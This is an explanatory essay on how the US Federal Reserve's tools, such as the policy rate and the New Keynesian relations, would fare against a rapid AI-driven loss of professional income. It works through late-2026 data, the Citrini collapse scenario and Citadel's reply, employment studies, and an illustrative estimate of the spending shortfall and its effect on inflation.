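# Can monetary policy cope with a rapid loss of white-collar income to AI?

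## What a central bank controls and why this shock is different

Central banks, the public institutions that issue countries' money, use monetary policy to manage interest rates and credit. They aim to keep prices stable and, in many countries, to keep people in work. The central bank of the United States is the Federal Reserve (the Fed). The Fed's methods developed around recessions in which households and firms spend less, sales drop and employers across the economy lay people off.

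A rapid loss of white-collar income to artificial intelligence would follow a different course. If AI systems took over much of the work of software developers, analysts, lawyers and managers within a few years, employers could produce as much as before without paying those workers' salaries. The people who lost their salaries would be among the country's heaviest spenders and largest mortgage borrowers. Nothing like this had happened on a national scale by early December 2026, when US unemployment was 4.0%, so assessing whether a central bank could cope relies on theory, models and comparison with past shocks. All of these depend on what a central bank can do.

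### The policy rate and how it reaches households

A central bank mainly controls one short-term interest rate, its policy rate. The Fed's is the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow reserve balances from one another overnight. Reserve balances are the deposits banks keep at the Fed and use to settle their customers' payments. According to the Federal Reserve's public explainer *Monetary Policy*, officials steer the rate by changing the interest the Fed pays on those balances. A bank has little reason to lend for less than it can earn by leaving its money at the Fed, and because reserves are abundant, a bank that needs to borrow them seldom has to pay much more than that. So when the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed officials who vote on rates, raises its target and the interest on reserves together, the federal funds rate rises too.

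The rate on overnight loans between banks affects the rest of the economy mainly through other interest rates. Rates on Treasury bills, short-term company debt and floating-rate loans move almost at once. Rates on long fixed loans depend on what lenders expect the policy rate to be over the life of the loan, so they often move before the Fed does. In the weeks before the FOMC's September 2026 meeting, yields on two- to ten-year Treasury securities rose by about 0.35 percentage points. A higher expected path for the policy rate and strong economic data caused part of the rise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), and market commentators also pointed to heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure.

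When interest rates fall, people buy more cars, appliances and other things on credit. Some homeowners refinance their mortgages and have cash left over. Share prices tend to rise, and people who own shares spend more. Firms make investments that looked marginal at the old rates, and a weaker dollar helps exporters. Employers then hire to meet the orders, and if orders outrun what they can produce, they raise prices. A rate increase has the opposite effects. All of this depends on people who borrow or own assets, or on firms with something to finance and sell, and the FOMC cannot choose which households benefit.

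Central banks also have little room to cut their policy rates below zero, because lenders can always hold cash, which pays zero. Economists call this limit the effective lower bound. The Fed reached it in December 2008, about fifteen months after it began cutting from 5.25%, and turned to other tools. It issued forward guidance, meaning public statements about where rates were likely to go, and bought roughly $3.7 trillion of longer-term bonds over six years to push down long-term rates, a policy called quantitative easing (QE).

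### Two goals and three benchmarks

Congress has given the Fed a dual mandate of maximum employment and stable prices. The FOMC interprets stable prices as 2% annual inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers the goods and services that households buy. Setting interest rates to return inflation to an announced figure like this is called inflation targeting. The target is above zero partly because a little inflation keeps interest rates a little higher in normal times, which leaves more room to cut them when the economy weakens. Warsh (2026) called 2% "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*, a speech he gave in August as the Fed's chairman.

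The Federal Reserve has no numerical target for employment. It defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain while prices stay stable, and that level depends mostly on things outside monetary policy, such as workers' skills and how easily employers find workers.

Economists use three benchmarks to judge how far the economy is from its goals. Potential output is what the economy can produce without adding to inflation. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output differs from potential, so an economy that could produce 100 and produces 98 has a gap of −2%. The natural unemployment rate, u\*, is the unemployment that remains when spending is sufficient and inflation is stable. It is never zero because some people are always between jobs. The neutral rate, r\*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains spending when the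 economy is in balance.

Nobody can measure any of these directly. Warsh said in his August speech that officials observe activity but can only infer what the economy is able to supply. They do publish longer-run estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* describes these as the values to which a policymaker expects the economy to converge if no new shocks arrive. In June 2026, they were 4.2% for unemployment, 2.0% for inflation and 3.1% for the policy rate, according to a table from Yardeni Research. Subtracting inflation from the policy rate gives a neutral rate of about 1.1%.

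### The two standard equations

Two relations connect the policy rate to jobs and prices. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, a paper by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives them in their New Keynesian form, the framework that central-bank researchers mostly use. In words, the first is that spending depends on the gap between the real interest rate and the neutral rate:

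$$\hat y_t = E_t\{\hat y_{t+1}\} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\hat r_t + \hat s_t\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the current output gap and $E_t\{\hat y_{t+1}\}$ is the gap people expect next period. The term $\hat r_t$ is the real rate minus r\*, where the real rate is the policy rate minus expected inflation. Changes in the extra margin that lenders charge are $\hat s_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is anything else that moves spending. The larger σ is, the less households and firms respond to interest rates.

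The expected gap on the right-hand side obeys the same equation one period later, so we can substitute that equation in and repeat this for each later period. If people expect the gap to close eventually, today's spending depends on the sum of all the rate gaps they expect from now on. A rate cut therefore does very little if everyone expects the FOMC to reverse it next quarter, and much more if people expect it to last. This is the point about long-term loans in algebraic form.

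The second relation is that inflation depends on slack, on costs and on expected inflation:

$$\pi_t = \kappa\,\hat y_t + \lambda\left(\hat w_t + \hat\tau_t - \hat a_t\right) + \beta\,E_t\{\pi_{t+1}\}$$

Inflation, $\pi_t$, rises with the output gap because producing more costs firms more when they are already stretched, and κ measures how strongly inflation responds. The terms in the bracket are costs that can change even when the gap doesn't. The real price of labour, materials and capital relative to its normal level is $\hat w_t$, while $\hat\tau_t$ covers frictions such as wage bargaining and financing costs. Productivity, $\hat a_t$, has a minus sign because it makes output cheaper. λ measures how strongly these costs affect prices. The last term reflects that firms that change prices only occasionally set them with next year's inflation in mind, and β is a little below 1.

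Textbooks often drop the bracketed term and keep only slack and expectations. Lenzu argues that this works only under restrictive assumptions, and that otherwise the output gap or the unemployment rate is not enough to account for inflation. This matters here because AI could change both productivity and the price of skilled labour.

### Demand shocks and supply shocks

A demand shock is a change in how much people want to spend, represented by a move in $\varepsilon_t$. When spending falls, the output gap turns negative, unemployment rises and inflation drops. Lower interest rates help with both unemployment and low inflation, so the central bank can pursue both goals with one tool. As a rough illustration, suppose each period is a year, σ is 1, and spending falls by 2% for one year. A real rate two points below neutral for that year would offset the fall. With a neutral real rate of 1.1%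 and expected inflation of 2%, the policy rate would have to go to about 1.1%. By the same arithmetic, if spending fell by much more than 3%, even a policy rate of zero would leave a gap.

A supply shock changes production costs or how much the economy can produce. Europe had one in 2026, when the European Central Bank (ECB) expected a larger and longer rise in energy prices to push inflation up and growth down, according to Xinhua's *ECB leaves interest rates unchanged* (2026). The goals of low inflation and high employment then conflict, because raising rates to lower inflation reduces employment, and cutting them to protect jobs adds to inflation. ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026) describes the Fed as facing this conflict in December, with pressure on both goals and essentially one tool to address them.

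Supply shocks can also be favorable. A jump in productivity lowers costs and raises potential output, so a central bank can let the economy grow faster without more inflation. But this works only if spending grows along with capacity.

### Where the United States starts from

As of 6 December 2026, the Fed is in the middle of raising rates. The FOMC voted 12–0 for an increase on 16 September (Federal Reserve, 2026), then held the policy rate at 3.75–4.00% on 28 October, with two members dissenting. It next meets on 8–9 December. Traders were still betting on a quarter-point rise to 4.00–4.25%, and had priced in two more rises for 2027, down from three before the latest jobs report (Saphir, 2026). The ECB's deposit rate is 2.5%, and the Bank of England has raised its policy rate to 4% (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

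Inflation is the reason for the increases. The PCE index rose 3.8% in the year to October, or 3.3% without food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The next figures are due on 23 December.

The jobs data are harder to read. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of around 90,000, and the government took 78,000 off its earlier estimates for September and October. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year, so fewer people were looking for work. Some analysts took the payroll figure as a warning, but Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics took the report as a sign of strength because he thinks the economy is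 at or near full employment, with hardly any idle workers left to hire. The economist Dean Baker, quoted by Xinhua in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising.

The benchmarks are mixed too. Unemployment of 4.0% is slightly below the Fed officials' longer-run figure of 4.2%, which points to a tight labour market. Whether the policy rate restrains spending depends on which inflation figure one subtracts from it. Investors and households still expect longer-term inflation close to 2%, which makes the real rate about 1.9%, or 0.8 points above neutral. For someone who expects the past year's 3.8% inflation to continue, the real rate is about 0.1%, one point below neutral. At his October press conference, Warsh said financial conditions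 had tightened since September but that he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

None of this looks like a collapse of professional work. Professional and business services added 17,000 jobs in November, while finance lost 5,000 (Daly, 2026, *Weak Jobs Report Unlikely to Derail Fed Rate Hike*). These figures cover only one month, and the professional category also includes temporary staffing and cleaning firms, so it could hide large changes in office employment. But Warsh noted in October that claims for unemployment insurance were at their lowest in generations.

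### When output holds up and salaries do not

Suppose an American company pays its analysts $1 billion a year, then replaces them with AI services that cost $300 million and produces as much as before. Of the $1 billion it spent on salaries, $300 million becomes revenue for the AI supplier and $700 million becomes extra profit for the company. If the supplier is also American, national output and national income hardly change, even though the analysts have lost their income.

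The two equations have no term for who receives the income. In their basic form they describe a single typical household, so moving a dollar from salaries to profits changes nothing. In a real economy, the effect depends on how much of the money the new recipients spend. If shareholders and AI firms spend it as fast as the analysts did, total spending holds up, and the analysts' loss is a problem of distribution, which interest rates can't fix. If they spend less of it, $\varepsilon_t$ turns negative and the economy has a demand shortfall, meaning total spending is too low to buy what it can produce. Lower rates can help with that. At present AI is adding to spending because firms are building the infrastructure for it. Warsh attributed more than half of this year's growth in business investment to that buildout. It's unclear how long this would last once salaries started to disappear.

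This kind of demand shortfall could also be hard to notice. Suppose an economy in balance produces 100, and in a year AI raises its potential output to 105 while spending rises to 102. Growth of 2% is respectable, but the output gap is nearly −3%. In an ordinary recession, falling GDP and profits are early warnings. Here both might look fine for some time, and the evidence would appear in the unemployment figures and in the bank accounts of one fairly small, well-paid group. A mild version of this combination appeared in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), in a year of weak hiring. But the shrinking labour force accounts for much of that weakness, so it would be a mistake to treat the weak hiring as an early sign of displacement by AI.

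Some of the lost jobs might never come back at any interest rate. Economists call this structural unemployment, which persists even when spending is sufficient because workers' skills, location or pay no longer match the jobs on offer. It would raise u\*, and if the FOMC kept cutting rates to get unemployment back to 4.2%, it would eventually do little but add to inflation. Lenzu expects AI to make it harder to tell a temporary downturn from a permanent shift in the benchmarks. A laid-off analyst loses the same salary in either case, and the FOMC would have to set its rate before it knew which case it faced.

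## Estimating how much income and spending would be lost

### The collapse scenario and the reply to it

The most widely read account of such a shock is a thought experiment, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it online in February as a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it frightened investors. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described that week's dip in share prices as possibly the first that a work of fiction had helped to cause.

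The scenario is a feedback loop. Companies replace office workers with AI, and their profit margins widen. They spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Those who lost their jobs spend less, so businesses that sell to consumers lose revenue and turn to AI to protect their own margins. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they expect to be laid off next. A product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and so many others do the same that drivers' pay falls too. Eventually lenders begin to doubt mortgages that had looked safe.

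In the memo's scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2%, which with today's labour force would mean about 10.5 million more people out of work than in November 2026. Labour's share of GDP also falls from 56% in 2024 to 46%. With US GDP at roughly $32 trillion, that is a loss of about $3.2 trillion a year in labour income. If each of the 10.5 million had earned $120,000, their lost pay would come to less than $1.3 trillion. The rest would have to come from lower pay for people who kept their jobs.

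Two days later, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by its strategist Frank Flight, which has two main arguments, one about speed and one about accounting. On speed, Flight wrote that firms have historically taken up new technologies along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. He also expected computing costs to slow adoption, because replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. In April, Flight added in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity.

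Flight also pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the share of Americans using AI daily at work was stable. The stable share is weaker evidence than it looks, because adoption that follows an S-curve is also flat just before it speeds up.

According to the accounting argument, the payroll that firms save becomes income for owners and AI suppliers, or reaches customers as lower prices. If measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, because GDP counts the same transactions as both output and spending. This rules out the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, because every dollar of recorded output is also somebody's income.

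But firms may still be unable to sell everything they can make. Suppose shareholders leave $100 of new profit in the bank, and nobody borrows it to spend or invest. Shops are left with $100 of unsold goods. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment, so the accounts balance. Next quarter the shops order less, factories cut production, and the accounts balance again at a lower level of output. The memo has GDP falling in 2027, which breaks no accounting rule. Citadel Securities conceded that owners spend a smaller share of extra income than wage earners do, and argued only that the share is well above zero.

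Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that some commentators compared the scenario to the "Engels' pause", a period of the British industrial revolution when output per person grew and wages stagnated. That episode shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades, but it's a poor precedent for a collapse in spending because Britain's economy kept growing.

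### Who earns the money and who spends it

Government surveys class a little over two-fifths of American workers as managers or professionals, but that group includes nurses and teachers, whose work is harder to automate with AI. A narrower group includes only management, business and finance, computing, engineering and law. Those fields had about 30 million jobs in May 2023, according to the government's survey of occupational pay. These jobs made up a fifth of all jobs and a third of all wages, and paid about $114,000 on average.

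Citrini Research's memo used a broader definition, under which white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending (things people can put off or do without). In the memo's scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. That is hard to reconcile with the 75% share, because if 2% of white-collar workers stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. To reach 3%, the people who lost their jobs would have to have spent twice as much on such things as the average white-collar worker, or many people who kept their jobs would have to cut back out of fear. The memo describes such fear, and it's plausible, but it means that much of the lost spending in the scenario comes from people who are still being paid.

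The firm's most quoted statistic is that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Moody's Analytics, an economic research company, published an estimate of about 49% in 2025, which it calculated by subtracting estimated savings from income for households at each income level. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks households what they buy, the top 10% by income account for a little under a quarter. Wealthy households under-report their spending or don't answer surveys, while any error in Moody's savings estimates becomes an error in its spending estimate. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

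This dispute matters less than it seems for a shock to salaries. The top tenth in the Moody's estimate includes business owners and retired people living on investments, who have no salary to lose to AI. It also began at a household income of around $250,000, well above what a single professional earning $120,000 makes. It's safer to start from the salaries themselves and estimate how much of that income people would stop spending.

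The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is how much a household changes its spending for each dollar of income it gains or loses. Savings seem to affect it more than income does, although economists usually expect people with high incomes to have a lower MPC. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021) studied Norwegian lottery winners and found that the MPC varied with the size of the prize, the winner's age and how much money the winner could easily access. After controlling for these, they found no systematic difference by income. Winners with little accessible money spent all of a small prize within the year, while winners with plenty of it spent slightly under half of a large one.

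Professionals usually have more savings to fall back on than other workers. In the Fed's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the typical household in the top tenth by income had about $110,000 in bank accounts, and the typical household in the bottom fifth had less than $1,000. But Kaplan, Violante and Weidner (2014) estimated that about a third of American households live paycheck to paycheck, and that most of these own substantial assets, such as a house or a pension, that they can't quickly turn into cash. A well-paid couple with a large mortgage can easily be in that position.

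### What people do after losing a job

Evidence on layoffs is more relevant than evidence on lottery prizes, because a lost career is a lasting loss rather than a one-off gain. Ganong and Noel (2019) tracked the bank accounts of Americans who lost their jobs and received unemployment benefits. Spending dropped by about 6% at the start of unemployment, then fell by less than 1% a month while the benefits lasted. When the benefits ran out, it fell by about 12% in a single month. Recipients could have known when their benefits would end, and a household that planned ahead would have saved for it. This suggests that many people cut back when money stops arriving, even if they could have predicted it.

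This implies that displaced professionals' spending would fall when they lost their jobs and again when their benefits ran out. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, so people laid off in January would run out in July. The first drop would probably also be deeper than 6%. Benefits replace around half of a typical worker's pay, but states cap them, mostly well below $1,000 a week, so someone who earned $2,300 a week would immediately lose a much larger share of their income. Larger savings would soften this. Citrini Research assumed that high earners could maintain an appearance of normality for two or three quarters, which is roughly consistent with the bank data.

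Davis and von Wachter (2011) used decades of Social Security earnings records to estimate longer-run losses for men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Their losses over the next twenty years were worth 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These are present values, which count later losses for less. For someone earning $120,000 before the layoff, the loss would be about $170,000 in a good labour market and about $340,000 in a bad one.

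A household that spread such a loss evenly over the twenty years would cut its spending by much less than its immediate loss of pay. At the 5% discount rate that Davis and von Wachter used, 1.4 years of pay is about $13,500 a year, and 2.8 years is $27,000. Divided by a first-year income loss of around $96,000, these cuts give an MPC of only 0.14 to 0.28. The bank data indicate that real households don't behave like this, and AI might also do more lasting harm than past layoffs. A laid-off factory manager could look for a similar job elsewhere, but there may be none if AI does the work everywhere. Someone who expects to earn $45,000 for good instead of $180,000 has little reason to wait before cutting back, and the MPC out of a loss like that is close to 1.

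### What AI had done to employment by late 2026

So far no one has found a large loss of professional jobs. Unemployment among Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November, down from 2.9% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Financial firms have shed 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but that is a small share of the industry's jobs. The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, and the share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year. Still, the number of people who want a job but aren't looking fell by about half a million in November, which is evidence against a growing number of discouraged professionals.

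The clearest changes in employment are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or do, and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% up to June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group, which is the 19% gap the paper is known for. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

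Most of this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little increase in layoffs. Workers over 25 had no comparable gap. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

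*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's household survey and reaches a more reassuring result. It covers graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is highest. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no jump. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café disappears from the exposed occupation in the ADP data but counts as employed in the survey. In that case, AI would be reducing young people's income without making them unemployed.

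Other researchers have found much the same. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas), found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and inferred that AI had barely affected total unemployment. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in exposed occupations, but firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Hernaes and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private employment in Norway and found that employment had grown almost equally since October 2022 in the most exposed occupations (0.1%) and the least exposed (0.3%).

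The California Governor's Office (2026) released a study of unemployment claims in June that found no large-scale AI layoffs in the state. But claims from workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had risen steadily in the San Francisco Bay Area, which makes it a place to watch. The researchers saw similar signs in technology-heavy industries and among exposed workers with degrees.

AI may also be affecting pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations by how much people actually use the AI model Claude for each occupation's tasks. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. It fell mainly on low-paid service workers, with no significant effect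 on top earners, which is the opposite of a loss concentrated among professionals. The finding also conflicts with the ADP study, in which employment adjusted and base pay did not. A fall in real pay across the whole economy is also easy to mistake for an effect of AI. Rainey reported that hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%.

*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them to a promotion. Three percent of today's workforce is nearly 5 million people, though the margin of error is about one percentage point either way and workers may not know why they were let go. Even if the figure is right, those losses were spread over three and a half years and all kinds of jobs, and unemployment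 is lower now than it was a year ago. American employers lay off or dismiss something like 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of them find other work. A shock on the scale of the scenario would require many more professionals to lose their jobs at once and fail to find comparable ones.

### Five million lost jobs

Nobody has observed such an event, so any estimate has to assume its size. This one assumes that 5 million US professionals, earning $120,000 on average, lose their jobs within a year. That is about one in six of the 30 million jobs in the narrower count, at a salary a little above the 2023 average. The job loss is far larger than any in the evidence above, and about half the rise in unemployment that Citrini Research imagined.

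Once all 5 million are out of work, their lost pay comes to $600 billion a year. If the layoffs were spread evenly over a year, the loss in that year would be about $300 billion.

Households lose less than the full amount. Someone who earned $120,000 paid about a quarter of it in tax, and unemployment benefits might replace another tenth, which would leave a loss of about 65% of pay. But most of these workers also lose health insurance and pension contributions, which are not in the $120,000 and are expensive to replace. A net income loss of 80% is a reasonable round figure, if a little high, and comes to $480 billion.

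With an MPC of 0.6, households would then spend $288 billion less. That MPC is higher than the lottery evidence gives for well-off people and much higher than careful planning would produce, but it's well below the figure for someone who expects never to recover the income. A GDP of $32 trillion makes the drop equal to 0.9% of output. (Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion and 2% of GDP in February, which implies a similar GDP.)

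The shops, restaurants and builders that lose these customers cut their own spending in turn. If each dollar of lost sales reduces domestic spending by another 33 cents, then 11 cents, and so on, the total loss is $1.50. This multiplier of 1.5 brings the shortfall to $432 billion, or about 1.4% of GDP, assuming the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged.

All of this leaves out the money the employers saved. Let $P$ be the saved payroll, $\ell$ the share of it that households lose after taxes and benefits, $m$ their MPC and $k$ the multiplier. Let $\theta$ be the share of the saved payroll that the new recipients spend in the United States, beyond what they would have spent anyway. Then

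$$\text{shortfall} = k\,P\,(\ell m - \theta).$$

With $\ell = 0.8$ and $m = 0.6$, the shortfall disappears when $\theta$ is 0.48, so if shareholders, AI companies and customers respend 48% of the saved payroll at home, total spending doesn't fall at all. At 24% the shortfall halves to about 0.7% of GDP. Above 48%, the layoffs would add to total spending, even though 5 million people had lost their salaries. The break-even share depends heavily on the MPC:

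| MPC of displaced households | First fall in spending | Shortfall after the multiplier, with nothing respent | Share of saved payroll that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $144 billion | 0.7% of GDP | 24% |
| 0.6 | $288 billion | 1.4% of GDP | 48% |
| 0.9 | $432 billion | 2.0% of GDP | 72% |

Whether 48% is likely depends on where the money goes. In an example from the Citrini Research memo, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so half of the saved payroll goes to AI suppliers. If they spent all of it on American engineers, electricity and construction, the gap would close even if the company's owners spent nothing. In practice, the suppliers would buy a lot of chips from Taiwan and keep some of the money as profit. If half of it left the country or went unspent, suppliers would spend 25% of the saved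 payroll in the United States. To reach 48%, the owners would have to spend another 23%, or nearly half of what they gained.

Owners are unlikely to spend that much directly, but higher share prices could also raise spending. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) estimated that Americans spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. In the illustrative shock, half of the saved payroll becomes $300 billion of extra profit, or roughly $240 billion after federal corporate tax. If investors expected the profits to last and valued them at 20 times a year's earnings, shares would gain about $4.7 trillion, and spending would rise by some $150 billion a year. That is 25% of the saved payroll, but the share would be lower because foreigners own some of the stock.

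Falling share prices would reduce spending by the same arithmetic. American shares were worth more than $60 trillion at the start of 2026. By the 3-cent estimate, the 38% fall in the memo would cut spending by around $700 billion a year, more than twice the direct effect of 5 million lost salaries. The stock market could therefore affect total spending more than the layoffs do, and share prices depend on whether investors think the firms that automate will still have customers.

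Unemployment would go up in any of these cases. Adding 5 million people to the 6.9 million already unemployed gives 11.9 million, or 7.0% of a labour force of 170.5 million. The lost sales would also eliminate some jobs, but some of the displaced professionals would find work or stop looking within the year, so 7% is a fair round figure.

Unemployment of 7% would normally accompany a much deeper slump in spending. Under Okun's law, a rule of thumb from past recessions, each percentage point of lost output goes with about half a point of extra unemployment. A 1.4% shortfall would therefore add only about 0.7 points, but in this scenario unemployment rises by 3 points. An official who judged the shortfall from the unemployment rate alone would estimate it at about 6% of GDP, more than four times the estimate from spending.

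## Working out what the shock does to inflation and the neutral rate

A shortfall in spending normally lowers inflation, because firms with spare capacity compete harder for customers and have less need to bid up pay. Estimates vary, but a common rule of thumb for the United States is that an output gap of −1% lowers inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points after a year. The 1.4% shortfall in the illustrative shock would then lower inflation by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is small when PCE inflation is 3.8%.

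Estimating the effect from unemployment gives a larger fall in inflation. Under Okun's law, the same rule of thumb implies that each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The shock raises unemployment by 3 points, so inflation would fall by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The actual effect depends on how far jobless professionals hold down pay in other occupations. Some would compete for work as drivers or office staff, but few could take a nurse's or an electrician's job. Even the larger estimate would leave inflation between 2.6% and 3.2% if nothing else changed.

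But AI also affects prices through the money companies invest in it and the costs it saves them. These effects would not happen at the same time as the layoffs.

### AI investment is already raising prices

A new data centre needs chips, transformers, copper, electricians and a lot of power, and suppliers can't quickly produce more of any of them. When several very large companies order at once, prices rise for other buyers too. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, put the capital investment that six major AI companies committed in 2025 at roughly $300 billion, and described higher memory-chip prices passing through to consumer electronics. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use as a research centre, projects that the five largest data-centre operators will spend over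 $1 trillion across 2025 and 2026. The two counts cover different companies, but together they suggest that spending has roughly doubled this year.

AI investment appears to be raising some prices, as one would expect. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, and that several Fed policymakers blamed AI infrastructure for increasing demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. The clearest evidence that AI is responsible comes from trade data. The BIS publication *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) compares US export prices for goods with high AI content with those for other goods. Over two years, prices rose markedly for the first group and fell or stayed roughly flat for the second, whereas general inflation would have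 raised both.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, told a Brazilian central bank conference on 19 November that "the AI buildout is exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation". He expected any relief from higher productivity to come only "in the future" and gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

This seems to explain only a small part of today's inflation. Phones, computers and similar equipment make up roughly 1% of the US consumer price index, so a 20% rise in their prices would add about 0.2 points to inflation. Electricity makes up about 2.5%. In one set of International Monetary Fund simulations, AI raises US electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030, which would add only about 0.2% to consumer prices over several years. The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for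 much of the world's oil, did more to raise energy prices in 2026. But prices excluding food and energy are also up 3.3%, so energy doesn't explain all of the inflation either.

AI's larger effect may be on total spending. The BIS cites estimates that AI-related investment contributed roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025, and rising share prices have encouraged shareholders to spend more. Yet Aldasoro and colleagues describe the inflationary effect so far as modest. One reason is that other spending has weakened. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that lower housing investment was offsetting the upward pressure that data centres put on interest rates.

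### Cheaper production would lower prices later

In the illustrative shock, employers keep $300 billion a year of the salaries they save, or about 0.9% of GDP. If competition forced them to pass all of it on to customers over three years, inflation would be about 0.3 points lower in each of those years. It would then return to its earlier rate unless employers kept making new savings, because a single round of savings lowers the price level only once.

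The same $300 billion can't both lower prices and raise profits. The earlier estimate that shares would gain about $4.7 trillion in value assumed that companies kept the money. If customers got it instead, shareholders would have much less to spend and everyone else's pay would buy more. Strong competition between companies would therefore lead to more disinflation and a smaller stock market boom.

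Before he became the Fed's chairman, Warsh argued that an AI productivity boom would let the Fed cut rates without raising inflation. But in an early 2026 poll of 45 economists, reported in the think tank American Action Forum's newsletter, *The Daily Dish*, almost 60% thought that AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 points over two years. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median estimate of AI's boost to productivity growth at around half a percentage point a year, and noted that the gains may build only gradually.

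Those forecasts assume that firms adopt AI at an ordinary pace. An employer that replaced a sixth of its professionals within a year would cut its costs much sooner. The laid-off workers would lose their salaries immediately, but customers might still wait for lower prices, because many firms change prices only about once a year, and a firm whose rivals haven't yet automated has little reason to cut them.

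### Whether people spend the gains before they arrive

Productivity gains can raise inflation even though they lower costs. Suppose an economy produces 100 now and everyone knows that AI will raise that to 105 in five years. Households that expect to be richer may spend 102 this year, when firms can still make only 100, and prices rise. If they wait until the extra income arrives, spending grows in step with capacity and inflation doesn't rise early. If many of them worry that AI will take their jobs, they may spend 98, and inflation falls even before AI has made anything cheaper.

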